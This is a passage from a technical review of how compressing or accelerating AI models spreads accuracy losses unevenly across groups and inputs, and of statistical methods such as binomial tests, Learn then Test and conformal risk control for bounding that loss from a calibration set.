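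The test used a 5% significance level, at which about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so chance can explain only a small share of the 372. With the weights stored in 16 bits, 58 classes passed, which is close to the number expected by chance and is best read as no effect. Rounding to 8 bits affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the scheme, so quantization spread its losses more evenly than heavy pruning did.

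Hooker and colleagues also identified individual images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set. The team asked 85 people to examine a sample. Of the affected images, 59% showed several objects that could each justify a label, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a label that was wrong or that the image could not support, compared with 9%. Some of the concentrated damage therefore fell on images with no clear right answer.

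*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) measured how pruning affects different groups of people. Its networks judged whether the person in a photograph from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, was blond. Average accuracy was 94.73% before pruning and 93.39% with 95% of the weights removed. The paper emphasises false alarms, meaning people with other hair colours whom the network labelled blond. The false-alarm rate rose by half for men, from 0.93% to 1.39%, but by only 6% for women, from 4.12% to 4.39%. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%, and the paper concludes that pruning preserves average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare groups.

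The paper's totals complicate that conclusion. Counting every kind of error, the rate rose from 2.37% to 2.95% for men and from 7.15% to 8.92% for women. Both rates rose by about 25%, but the increase in percentage points was three times as large for women. The percentage-point increase matters more to an operator with a limit on lost answers, because it is what users experience. The pattern by age is more consistent, with older people having the larger increase on both measures. Their error rate rose by 2.1 points, compared with 1.1 for younger people.

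These two papers gave reason to expect that compression hurts minorities, and Gee and colleagues tested this on text. They compressed the language model BERT in 18 ways, including pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They trained each version five times and recorded its average accuracy and the accuracy of its worst group. The worst group did worse than with the original model in 16 of the 18 versions on one dataset and in 17 of 18 on another, the Supreme Court opinions with the tiny groups. The third dataset consists of online comments that the model must label as toxic or not, with groups defined by the correct label and by whether the comment mentions a demographic identity. On this dataset, 11 of the 18 versions improved the worst group's accuracy. Gee and colleagues suspect that the full-size model overfits this dataset and that a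 smaller one generalises better, but they did not test this.

Three of the results for online comments show how little the average reveals:

| Version of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.96% | 52.22% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 92.40% | 35.16% |
| 8-bit, trained to tolerate rounding | 92.50% | 60.24% |

The two 8-bit models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same average, but one is 25 points better for the worst-served group. An operator who compared only size and average would have no good reason to prefer it.

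Wu and colleagues found that compression reduced language models' accuracy proportionally more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones, which language models already struggle with. They compressed three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 methods, most of them at several strengths. They tested the compressed models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, which they split into thirds by the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page. For each third they computed a retention rate, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. The most obscure third had a higher retention rate than the most popular third in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The compressed models were still usually more accurate on the popular questions.

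On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, obscure facts had the higher retention rate in 82 of the 105 combinations. The retention rate also makes losses look smaller in groups that start with low accuracy, because gained answers offset lost ones and a group with few right answers has many wrong ones that might turn right. Wu and colleagues also report the share of previously correct answers that each group lost, ignoring gains. By that measure, popular facts did worse in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. The reversal is therefore well supported for PopQA but doubtful as a general rule. Even so, neither benchmark supports the assumption that obscure facts are lost first.

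*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) measured translation into English with COMET, an automatic quality score. Among the languages tested, those with the lowest scores before quantization tended to lose the most. Rounding Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits lowered the score by 0.3 points for French and 1.5 for Japanese, but by 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam.

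Compression can also do serious damage in languages that are widely spoken or well resourced. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 on English text, 3.04 on Japanese and 4.37 on Arabic. Perplexity rose only slightly more on French and Spanish than on English. The other study found almost no harm to Japanese, so an operator who had read only that one would have considered the language safe. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models, numbers of bits and measures.

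Large losses can fall on particular kinds of input as well as on particular groups of people. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that the loss from 4-bit rounding grew with the length of the input, reaching an average drop of up to 23% at 128,000 tokens. The drop was up to five times as large in other languages as in English. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on mathematics problems hardly changed at the two easiest of five difficulty levels but fell much more at the other three. A validation set of short, easy questions would miss the losses on long inputs and harder problems.

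This evidence suggests that an operator cannot assume in advance which group a compressed or accelerated model will harm. Rare groups often lose more accuracy than others, but sometimes they lose less or even gain. The result can depend on the method, the dataset and whether the study measures loss as a percentage or in percentage points.

### Answers from missing evidence

Most of these studies measure which groups lost accuracy but don't establish why. Token dropping is an exception, because an experimenter can check which parts of the input the accelerated model received.

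In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used POPE, a benchmark of 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The original model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, turns each photograph into 576 tokens. The pruned versions kept 64 or 128 of them and did not mark for the language model where tokens were missing. For 4,053 questions about objects that were in the photograph, the researchers had outlines of the object, so they could work out which tokens covered it.

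In one photograph, a bus fills much of the frame. A selection rule that keeps the 64 tokens with the most attention retained 3% of the bus's area, and the model answered with a confidence of 0.96 that there was no bus. Another rule, which spreads its 64 tokens over the image, retained 12% of the bus's area, and the model answered correctly.

Across seven selection rules and the two budgets, pruning removed all the tokens of the object asked about in 4,557 answers. The pruned model was right in 17% of these cases, while the original was right in 59% on the same questions. Average confidence was 0.82 for the pruned model and 0.80 for the original. The pruned model's accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give because the right answer to all of these questions is yes. The model received only the empty part of the street, which made no look like the right answer.

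Some rules delete the evidence much more often than others. With 64 tokens, FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they get from the last token of the prompt, removed the whole object in 31% of the questions. A rule based on attention inside the image encoder (CLS attention) did so in 12%, and rules that avoid keeping redundant tokens in 1% to 7%. Covering the image well overall was not enough to keep the object. FastV and CDPruner covered the image equally well by the team's measure, but CDPruner removed the whole object in only 1.3% of the questions.

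These cases also illustrate dilution. Under CLS attention, overall accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.5%. The 504 questions whose object disappeared account for almost two-fifths of that fall, although they make up only 5.6% of the benchmark.

A low score on these questions does not prove that the missing tokens caused the errors, because objects that vanish completely may be small or hard to recognise, and the original model did relatively badly on them too. To test the cause, Tan and colleagues edited the selections while keeping the budget at 64 tokens. They took the questions whose object had disappeared and replaced up to eight of the kept tokens, chosen at random, with the tokens that covered most of the object. As a control, they replaced the same kept tokens with random ones from outside the object. They also ran the reverse experiment on a coverage-based rule, taking questions whose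 object had survived and swapping all the object's tokens for others. The control for this experiment swapped tokens that did not belong to the object.

| Rule and edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy in control | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention, object put back | 12.5% | 61.7% | 13.3% | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| FastV, object put back | 5.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% | 0.910 | 0.825 |
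| Coverage, object taken out | 83.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 0.866 | 0.776 |

Putting back at most eight tokens brought accuracy close to the original model's, which was 57.1% on the first set of questions and 68.1% on the second. Putting back other tokens made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that the deletion caused most of these errors. Average confidence fell when the object was restored, even though most of the answers became right.

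The pattern also appeared in a newer family of models. When FastV kept 11% of the tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it removed the object in 52% of the questions. The model answered 18% of these questions correctly, and its average confidence on them was 0.84, the same as on questions where part of the object survived.

The direct evidence covers only questions about whether an object is present, because the method needs outlines of the object. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked to describe the photographs instead, the attention-based rules made it mention 15% to 34% fewer objects. This is consistent with the same explanation but doesn't prove it. Pruning had little effect on the same model's answers to a set of science questions. The model answered 63.8% of them correctly with the image and 58.9% without, so the images contained little useful information for pruning to remove.

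### Why a confidence threshold misses these errors

The early-exit rule, applied to tokens, is a poor safeguard when evidence has been deleted. It accepts the accelerated model's answer when that model is confident and runs the original model otherwise.

Let q be the question and S the set of tokens that the selection rule keeps. The model computes both its answer and its confidence from these alone:

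answer = f(q, S), confidence = g(q, S).

If two photographs left the same kept tokens, but only one had a bus, in the discarded part, the model would answer a question about whether there is a bus the same way for both, with the same confidence. One answer would be wrong, and any confidence threshold would accept both or reject both. Real photographs seldom match this exactly, because the image encoder mixes some information from the whole picture into every token. But the measured confidences suggest that very little of that information gets through.

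The wrong answer for the bus photograph had a confidence of 0.96, so an exit rule with a threshold of 0.9 would accept it. With FastV and 64 tokens, 24% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 5.7% for the original model. The operator could raise the threshold above 0.96, but the many correct answers with lower confidence would then also go to the original model, and most of the saving would disappear.

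Recalibrating the confidence does not solve this problem. The standard method, temperature scaling, stretches or shrinks all the confidences so that they match the accuracy on average. It reduces FastV's average mismatch from 0.214 to 0.041, but it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and an exit rule depends on that ranking. The usual measure of the ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance). FastV's AUROC was 0.674 both before and after scaling, compared with 0.801 for the original model.

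Tan and colleagues did find one correction that helped. Most of the errors were "no" answers about objects that were present, so treating a "no" as less reliable than a "yes" raised the AUROC to at least 0.81 for every rule. The correction depends on the yes-or-no format and has no obvious equivalent for open questions.

The choice of selection rule matters more. With the rules that avoid redundant tokens, the AUROC was between 0.810 and 0.819, slightly better than the original's, because those rules rarely delete the evidence. An operator can also choose the threshold on a calibration set, as Tan and colleagues do. This limits the average rate of changed answers under any rule, but it sends more questions to the original when confidence is unreliable.

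The same difficulty arises with text. A language model caches two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it processes. To save memory, some systems permanently delete the entries that seem least important. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when half of the cache was deleted in a summarisation task, the remaining half held 92% of the total importance on average, but less than 50% in 89 instances of a single trial.

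Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, prove that a system of this kind cannot estimate its own error from what it keeps. One component of the model outputs a weighted average of the stored values,

y = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value for token i and aᵢ its weight. Suppose the deletion rule looks only at keys and past queries, as many do. Add the same vector, c times a unit vector u, to every deleted value. The rule deletes the same tokens as before, so everything that remains is unchanged, including any warning signal computed from it. The output that the full cache would have given, however, moves by

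c·u·(Σ_deleted aᵢ / Σ_all aᵢ),

and c can be as large as one likes. The error can therefore be negligible or enormous while the system's information stays exactly the same. In a real model, Xie and Alanwar shuffled the deleted values and moved the true error from 0.014 to 0.898 without changing anything that the system had kept. In one of their demonstrations, an assistant with 15% of its cache left invented an office wifi password with 97.7% confidence.

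This result describes the worst case, and losses in ordinary use can be much smaller. In about 74,000 test runs on long documents, Xie and Alanwar found that deleting part of the cache did little damage when the system already had the question and could keep what was relevant. On one set of questions, accuracy was 51.5% with the full cache and 51.6% with a quarter of it. When the system had to delete before the question arrived, it got wrong 40% to 58% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full cache.

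In these tests, confidence predicted reasonably well whether an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.73 to 0.80). But among the wrong answers, it could not separate errors caused by the deletion from errors the full cache would also have made (0.47 to 0.54). Xie and Alanwar separated the two better (0.65 to 0.75) by deleting tokens at random with known probabilities, which lets the system estimate what it has lost, as a pollster estimates sampling error.

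Quantization and pruning leave the input intact, but they can also replace correct answers with wrong ones that look sound. After Wu and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits with a common method, the model got wrong 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Its median confidence in these new errors, after recalibration, was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how popular the subject was. The original model answered only 26% of all the questions correctly, so the new errors looked more trustworthy than a typical answer.

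Early exit by depth has a related weakness, even though the model receives the whole input. An exit rule needs to identify the wrong answers that further computation would correct, which are only some of the wrong answers. *LEV* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly and can stop after any pass. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, but it was close to chance at identifying the wrong answers that more passes would fix, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.61. A rule based on that confidence runs more passes on many doubtful questions without improving the answers, and stops early on some questions that more passes would have corrected.

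## Bounding the average loss from a finite sample

An average can hide large losses, but it is the easiest quantity to bound, and bounds on tails and groups reuse many of the same tools. The running example in this section is an operator who has a calibration set of n = 100 inputs, wants the risk to be at most α = 0.05, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.1 of being wrong about that. Unless stated otherwise, the loss is 1 for a lost answer and 0 for anything else.

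### One version, tested once

Suppose the operator has built a single 4-bit model and settled every detail of it before looking at the calibration set. If its true risk is R and the inputs are independent, the number of lost answers K follows a binomial distribution:

P(K ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

The operator counts k lost answers and asks how often a model with a risk of exactly 5% would do this well by luck. That probability is the p-value:

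p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).

| Lost answers in 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value at a target of 5% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 11.8% | 25.8% | 43.6% | 61.6% |

The operator approves the model if p ≤ δ, which here means at most one lost answer. A model with a risk above 5% loses so few answers even less often than the table shows, so the chance of approving an unsafe model is at most δ. The naive rule, which approves any model with an observed loss of 5% or less, would accept up to five lost answers and approve a model with a risk of exactly 5% in 62% of cases.

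The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the risk, namely the largest R at which k or fewer losses would still have a probability of at least δ. One lost answer in 100 gives a limit of 3.8%, and two give 5.2%. With no lost answers, the limit has a simple formula. Setting (1 − R)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no losses, equal to δ gives

R = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.3%. A model that loses no answers on those inputs could therefore still lose three in every thousand on average. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the limit to only 0.69%.

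A small calibration set also makes the test reject many good models. With 100 inputs, the test allows one lost answer, and a model with a true risk of 2% has only a 40% chance of staying within that limit. With 1,000 inputs, the test allows 40 lost answers, and even a model with a true risk of 3% passes about 97% of the time.

### Graded losses

The binomial formula works only if each loss is 0 or 1. For graded losses between 0 and 1, the simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If R̂ is the average loss on the calibration set, then

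P(R̂ ≤ R − x) ≤ exp(−2nx²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the running example the margin is 10.7 percentage points, so this bound cannot certify a 5% target even if every loss is zero. Certifying that target would take 461 inputs with zero loss, whereas the binomial test needs 45. The margin is wide because it allows for losses that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which vary much more than losses that average a few percent.

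Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compare several tighter bounds. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound takes the smaller of two limits on the probability of seeing an average as low as R̂ when the true risk is α:

exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

and

e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉).

The first is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality that accounts for how close the risk is to zero. The second comes from Bentkus, who showed that the probability of a misleadingly low sample average is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as high for graded losses as for 0–1 losses with the same risk. With this bound, the operator can approve a model with an average graded loss of up to 1.1%.

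The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound also uses the spread of the losses. If all the losses are similar, their average is a reliable guide to the risk. The bound works like a betting game. To test a candidate value R, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each calibration input that its loss will be below R. The bet on input i multiplies the gambler's money by

1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − R),

where Lᵢ is the loss and the stake νᵢ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier inputs. If the true risk is R, every bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So when the gambler turns one coin into more than ten, the operator can rule out R at 90% confidence. The upper limit is the smallest R that the operator can rule out in this way. The formula for the stake makes it larger when earlier losses have varied little, which is how a small spread leads to a tighter limit.

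Suppose the cheaper version loses exactly 0.02 on each of the 100 inputs:

| Bound | Upper limit on the risk at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 12.7% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 6.6% |
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas | 4.4% |

Only the last of these certifies the 5% target. Bates and colleagues recommend it for graded losses and the exact binomial calculation for 0–1 losses. They advise against the textbook normal approximation (the average plus a multiple of its standard error) when the risk is small, because in their simulations it often fell below the stated confidence level. For example, in the extreme case where the sample contains no losses, the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the upper limit.

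All of these bounds need a known maximum loss. Bates and colleagues prove that without a maximum or some other restriction, no useful finite-sample bound exists, because a very rare and large loss could be missing from any sample. KL divergence has no maximum, so an operator who wants a guarantee has to cap it or use a bounded measure such as total variation. These bounds also apply to the net loss after the rescaling described earlier, but its range is twice as wide, so Hoeffding's margin doubles.

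Bates and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, about 1,000 inputs for a target near 10% and about 10,000 for a target near 0.1%. The second figure looks optimistic for 0–1 losses, because 10 lost answers in 10,000 give an observed rate of 0.1% but an upper limit of 0.154% at 90% confidence.

### Why choosing a setting breaks the bound

These bounds hold for a version the operator picked before seeing the calibration data. In practice, operators try many settings and keep the one that uses the least compute among those that pass. Suppose there are 50 settings, all with a true risk of 6%. Each has a 1.5% chance of losing at most one answer in 100. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 53%, and any that passes is unsafe. Real settings tend to make many of the same errors, which lowers this chance, but the operator doesn't know by how much.

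Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, points out that this problem is inherent in ordinary pruning. Engineers remove some weights, check the validation accuracy, and decide whether to remove more. Each check is a statistical test, although few people treat it as one.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, is to approve a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/m, where m is the number of settings. The chance of approving any unsafe setting is then at most m × δ/m = δ. However, approval becomes harder as m grows. With 100 inputs, a perfect record has a p-value of 0.592%. That is low enough to pass when there are 16 settings, but with 17 the threshold falls to 0.588% and no setting can pass.

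Three less wasteful methods use the fact that settings usually have a natural order, from cautious to aggressive. Imagine that the operator is choosing an exit threshold and gets these results on the 100 inputs:

| Exit threshold λ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

At a threshold of 1.00, the full model answers everything. The naive rule selects a threshold of 0.65. With nine settings, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 1.1%, so it allows no lost answers and selects a threshold of 0.95.

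### Upper confidence bounds

Bates and colleagues compute an upper limit R̂⁺(λ) for each setting at confidence 1 − δ, without any correction for the number of settings. The operator starts at the most cautious setting and lowers λ for as long as the limit stays below the target:

λ̂ = inf{λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ}.

In the example, the limits are 2.3%, 2.3%, 3.8%, 3.8% and then 5.2%, so the operator stops at 0.85.

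The theorem assumes that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, and that the upper limit is valid at each setting taken separately. It also assumes that the risk R(λ) is continuous and never increases as λ increases, and that at least one setting has a risk of at most α. Under these assumptions, R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ.

To prove this, let λ* be the lowest setting whose risk is at most α. Because the risk is continuous, R(λ*) is exactly α. If the operator chooses an unsafe setting, that setting must lie below λ*, so the operator must have found an upper limit below α at λ*. That limit is wrong, and the limit at any one setting is wrong with probability at most δ. An unsafe choice always requires an error at λ*, so its probability is at most δ however many settings the operator examines.

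### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. For each setting λⱼ on a finite list, the hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe, R(λⱼ) > α, and a small p-value is evidence against it. The operator then applies any testing procedure that keeps the chance of even one false approval at or below δ. If Λ̂ is the set of approved settings, the conclusion is

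P(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂) ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee covers all the approved settings together, so the operator can choose whichever needs the least compute, even if they reuse the same data to choose. The theorem needs valid p-values, which the binomial and Hoeffding–Bentkus formulas provide for independent inputs. The risk can vary with λ in any way.

Bonferroni's correction is one suitable procedure, but fixed-sequence testing usually approves more settings. The operator puts the settings in order before seeing the calibration data, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary because the operator cannot approve any unsafe setting without first approving the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses the same argument.

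In the example, the operator approves 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and stops at 0.80. The operator cannot then approve 0.75, even though only one answer was lost there, because skipping over failures would bring back the original problem of choosing a threshold that did well only by chance among many.

This is the same answer that the upper confidence bounds gave, because an upper limit below α and a p-value below δ express the same result. Both methods go down the list in order and stop at the same place if they use the same bound. The rule of Bates and colleagues is therefore valid on a finite list even when the risk is not monotone. A monotone risk helps the method get further down the list, since a temporary rise in the risk can stop it long before it reaches the safe setting that uses the least compute.

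Jazbec and colleagues recommend upper confidence bounds over Learn then Test for early exit because the bounds saved more computation in their experiments. However, they computed the upper confidence bounds with the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas method and let correct answers gained by exiting early offset those lost. For Learn then Test, they used Hoeffding–Bentkus and set gains to zero. These differences, rather than the testing procedure, probably explain the extra savings. Learn then Test accepts any valid p-value, including one from the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound on a rescaled net loss.

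For pruning, Alvarez applies fixed-sequence testing to a grid of pruning ratios, starting from no pruning. Engineers usually prune until validation accuracy drops too far, which already follows this order and so needs no correction for repeated checks. But they leave no margin for chance, so in the running example they would stop at the sixth lost answer when they should stop at the second.

An operator who doesn't know where the safe settings are can start walks from several places. With five starting points, each walk uses a level of δ/5. Angelopoulos and colleagues also considered a bound that holds at every setting at once, but in one of their applications it was very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 inputs.

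### Conformal risk control

An operator who only needs a guarantee in expectation can be less cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose

λ̂ = inf{λ : (n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α},

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss. For 0–1 losses, this amounts to adding one imaginary input that the cheaper version gets wrong. Four lost answers in 100 become five in 101, which is 4.95% and passes. Five become six in 101, which is 5.9% and fails. On the table of exit thresholds, the formula picks 0.70.

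The calibration inputs and the future input need only be exchangeable. The loss on each individual input must never increase as λ increases, and it must be at most α at the most cautious setting. (On a continuous range of settings, the losses must also be right-continuous, a technical condition about jumps.) Under these assumptions,

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the future input and the average runs over both the calibration set and that input. If the inputs are independent, this is the same as E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α.

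The proof starts with a hypothetical operator who already knows the loss on the future input and can therefore choose the lowest setting, λ′, at which the average loss over all n + 1 inputs is at most α. The order of the inputs doesn't affect λ′, and by exchangeability the future input is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α. The real operator doesn't know the future loss, so they assume the worst value, B, and choose a setting at least as cautious as λ′. Because the loss on every input does not increase as the setting becomes more cautious, the expected loss on the future input is still at most α.

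The rule is also not much more conservative than necessary. If the inputs are independent, the losses are never negative, and the probability that an input's loss jumps at any particular setting is zero, then the expected risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). This lower bound is 3.0% in the running example.

The requirement on the most cautious setting is easy to overlook. Running the original model on everything normally meets it when loss is measured against that model's own outputs, because the loss is then zero. The original model's mistakes violate the requirement if loss is measured against the right answers. Run-to-run variation also violates it when a model chooses its words at random.

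### What each step of caution buys

The naive rule allows five lost answers in 100, the conformal rule four, and the binomial test one. The effect of these differences on the risk can be calculated exactly in a simple case, where the operator can set λ to any value and each input has its own cut-off, drawn from a continuous distribution, below which the compressed or accelerated model loses the answer. If a rule allows k lost answers, the operator lowers λ to the (k + 1)-th highest cut-off in the calibration set. The risk of the chosen setting then follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, whose mean is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The risk exceeds 5% whenever a setting with a risk of exactly 5% would have lost k answers or fewer, so the probability that it exceeds 5% is the p-value from the first table.

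| Rule | Lost answers allowed | Average risk of the chosen setting | Calibration sets that lead to a risk above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal | 4 | 4.95% | 44% |
| Binomial | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Allowing one fewer lost answer in the sample brings the average risk below the 5% target. The conformal guarantee covers only this average, and 44% of operators who follow it still end up with a risk above 5%. Lowering the allowance by three more answers makes that rare, but the typical operator then runs a setting with a risk of 2% and forgoes the savings that a 5% risk would have allowed.

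The binomial test becomes less conservative with more data. With 1,000 inputs, the three rules allow 50, 49 and 40 lost answers, and the average risk under the binomial test rises to 4.1%. The conformal rule still leads to a risk above 5% in about 48% of cases, but the excess is smaller because the standard deviation of the chosen setting's risk falls from 2.1 percentage points to 0.7. An operator with thousands of calibration inputs may find that acceptable. I expect most operators with 100 inputs and only one chance to calibrate would prefer the binomial test.

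### When more computation makes an answer worse

Risk can be monotonic on average without being monotonic for every input. The average risk may fall steadily as the model computes more, even though on some inputs an early answer is right and a later one is wrong, which researchers call overthinking. Jazbec and colleagues found that average performance generally improved from exit to exit in the image classifiers they tested, but they cite several studies in which predictions for individual inputs got worse.

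In the table of exit thresholds, the number of lost answers falls from two to one when the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.75, so at least one input does better with less computation. Fixed-sequence testing remains valid here, but conformal risk control loses its guarantee because its proof requires every input's loss to be monotone in the threshold.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse how badly it can fail. Take m settings that each lose a fraction p of answers, with independent errors, and one fully cautious setting that loses none. If q is the chance that a given risky setting passes the conformal rule, the expected loss is

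p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With 100 inputs, a target of 5% and p = 10%, q is 2.4%. The expected loss rises from 2.1% with 10 risky settings to 7.0% with 50 and 9.1% with 100, because trying more settings makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck.

This example also contradicts a result in Jazbec and colleagues' paper, which states that a monotone average risk is enough for the conformal rule. The average risk here is p at every risky setting and zero at the last, so it never increases with λ, but the guarantee still fails. The proof wrongly treats the future input's expected loss at λ′ as equal to the expected risk at λ′. That would be correct if the setting were chosen without the future input, but λ′ depends on it. The error probably matters little in practice for early exit, because neighbouring thresholds give most inputs the same answer, and the average losses in Jazbec and colleagues'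 experiments stayed within their targets. An operator who wants a proof still needs another method.

One option, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, is to make the losses monotone by replacing each input's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. Suppose one input in the table is lost at 0.80 but not at any lower threshold. The operator now counts it as lost at every lower threshold too, which raises the count at 0.70 from four to five, so the conformal rule picks 0.75 instead. The guarantee holds again, but the method becomes very cautious if many inputs switch between lost and not lost as the threshold rises.

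Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the original losses and lower the target. For independent inputs, losses between 0 and 1, and m settings of which the most cautious has a risk within the target, they prove that the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

Aiming for α − D therefore achieves α, provided the most cautious setting meets that lower target. With 100 settings and 1,000 inputs, D is 5.6 percentage points, so this adjustment cannot guarantee a 5% target. With 10,000 inputs, D is 1.8 points, so the rule must aim for 3.2% to guarantee 5%. The paper also shows that the conformal rule cannot avoid an excess of this order in the worst case.

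Fixed-sequence testing is a more efficient way to get the same kind of guarantee. If the risk is at most 4% with probability 99%, and can never exceed 100%, its expected value is at most 4% + 1% = 5%. With 1,000 inputs, the binomial test for a 4% risk at 99% confidence allows 25 lost answers, however many settings are on the list. The disadvantage is that a temporary rise in the risk partway through the list can stop the testing early.

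Other work relies on stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration input hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits the original proof into two steps, showing first that monotone losses make the choice stable and then that stability controls the risk. Other sources of stability can therefore replace monotonicity. If each loss changes smoothly with λ, and the average loss crosses the target steeply and doesn't come close to it elsewhere, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For arbitrary bounded losses on a grid, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. It is hard to know how stable a real system is. For one application, Angelopoulos suggests estimating stability by resampling the calibration data, but a guarantee based on an estimate is not strictly a finite-sample guarantee.

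The direction of the search also matters. The standard conformal rule takes the most aggressive setting that passes, wherever it is on the list. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from the safest setting and moves towards more aggressive ones, with guarantees that depend on smoothness and stability. In the example with independent errors, if an operator searched in this direction and stopped at the first failure, they would choose a risky setting only if the first risky one passed. The chance of that is 2.4%, so the expected loss would be at most 0.24%, however many settings there were.

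### Several settings and several risks

Learn then Test can be used when an operator wants to adjust several settings at once, such as an exit threshold, a token-pruning ratio and the number of bits. It can also be used when there are several limits to meet, for example at most 5% lost answers and at most a certain increase in the Brier loss.

When there are several risks, the operator computes a p-value for each risk at a given setting and uses the largest. The operator does not need to divide δ among the risks. If a setting is unsafe, at least one risk is above its limit, and the p-value for that risk is at most δ with probability at most δ. The setting passes only if all its p-values are at most δ, so an unsafe setting passes with probability at most δ.

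Testing is harder when several quantities are adjustable. Twenty exit thresholds, twenty pruning ratios and three bit widths make 1,200 combinations. With Bonferroni's correction, at least 184 inputs would be needed, even if no answers were lost. Fixed-sequence testing needs an order for the combinations, and it is not obvious whether a low exit threshold with light token pruning is more cautious than a high threshold with heavy pruning.

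Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Learn then Test*. They divide the permitted error δ among a network of settings, and when a setting passes, its share goes to its neighbours. They tested this on a problem with two thresholds and two risks. With δ = 10%, the chosen settings exceeded a limit in 10% of random splits of the data, so the method used all of the permitted error.

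Pareto testing, a method from Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, learns the order from data. It has two stages, each with its own part of the calibration set:

1. On the first part, the operator estimates the cost and the risks of many combinations and discards every combination that another one beats. If one combination costs 40% as much as the original and loses 4% of answers, there is no reason to keep one that costs 45% and loses 4.5%. The combinations that remain form the Pareto frontier, on which any further saving means accepting more of some risk. The operator sorts them from the safest to the riskiest by their estimated p-values.
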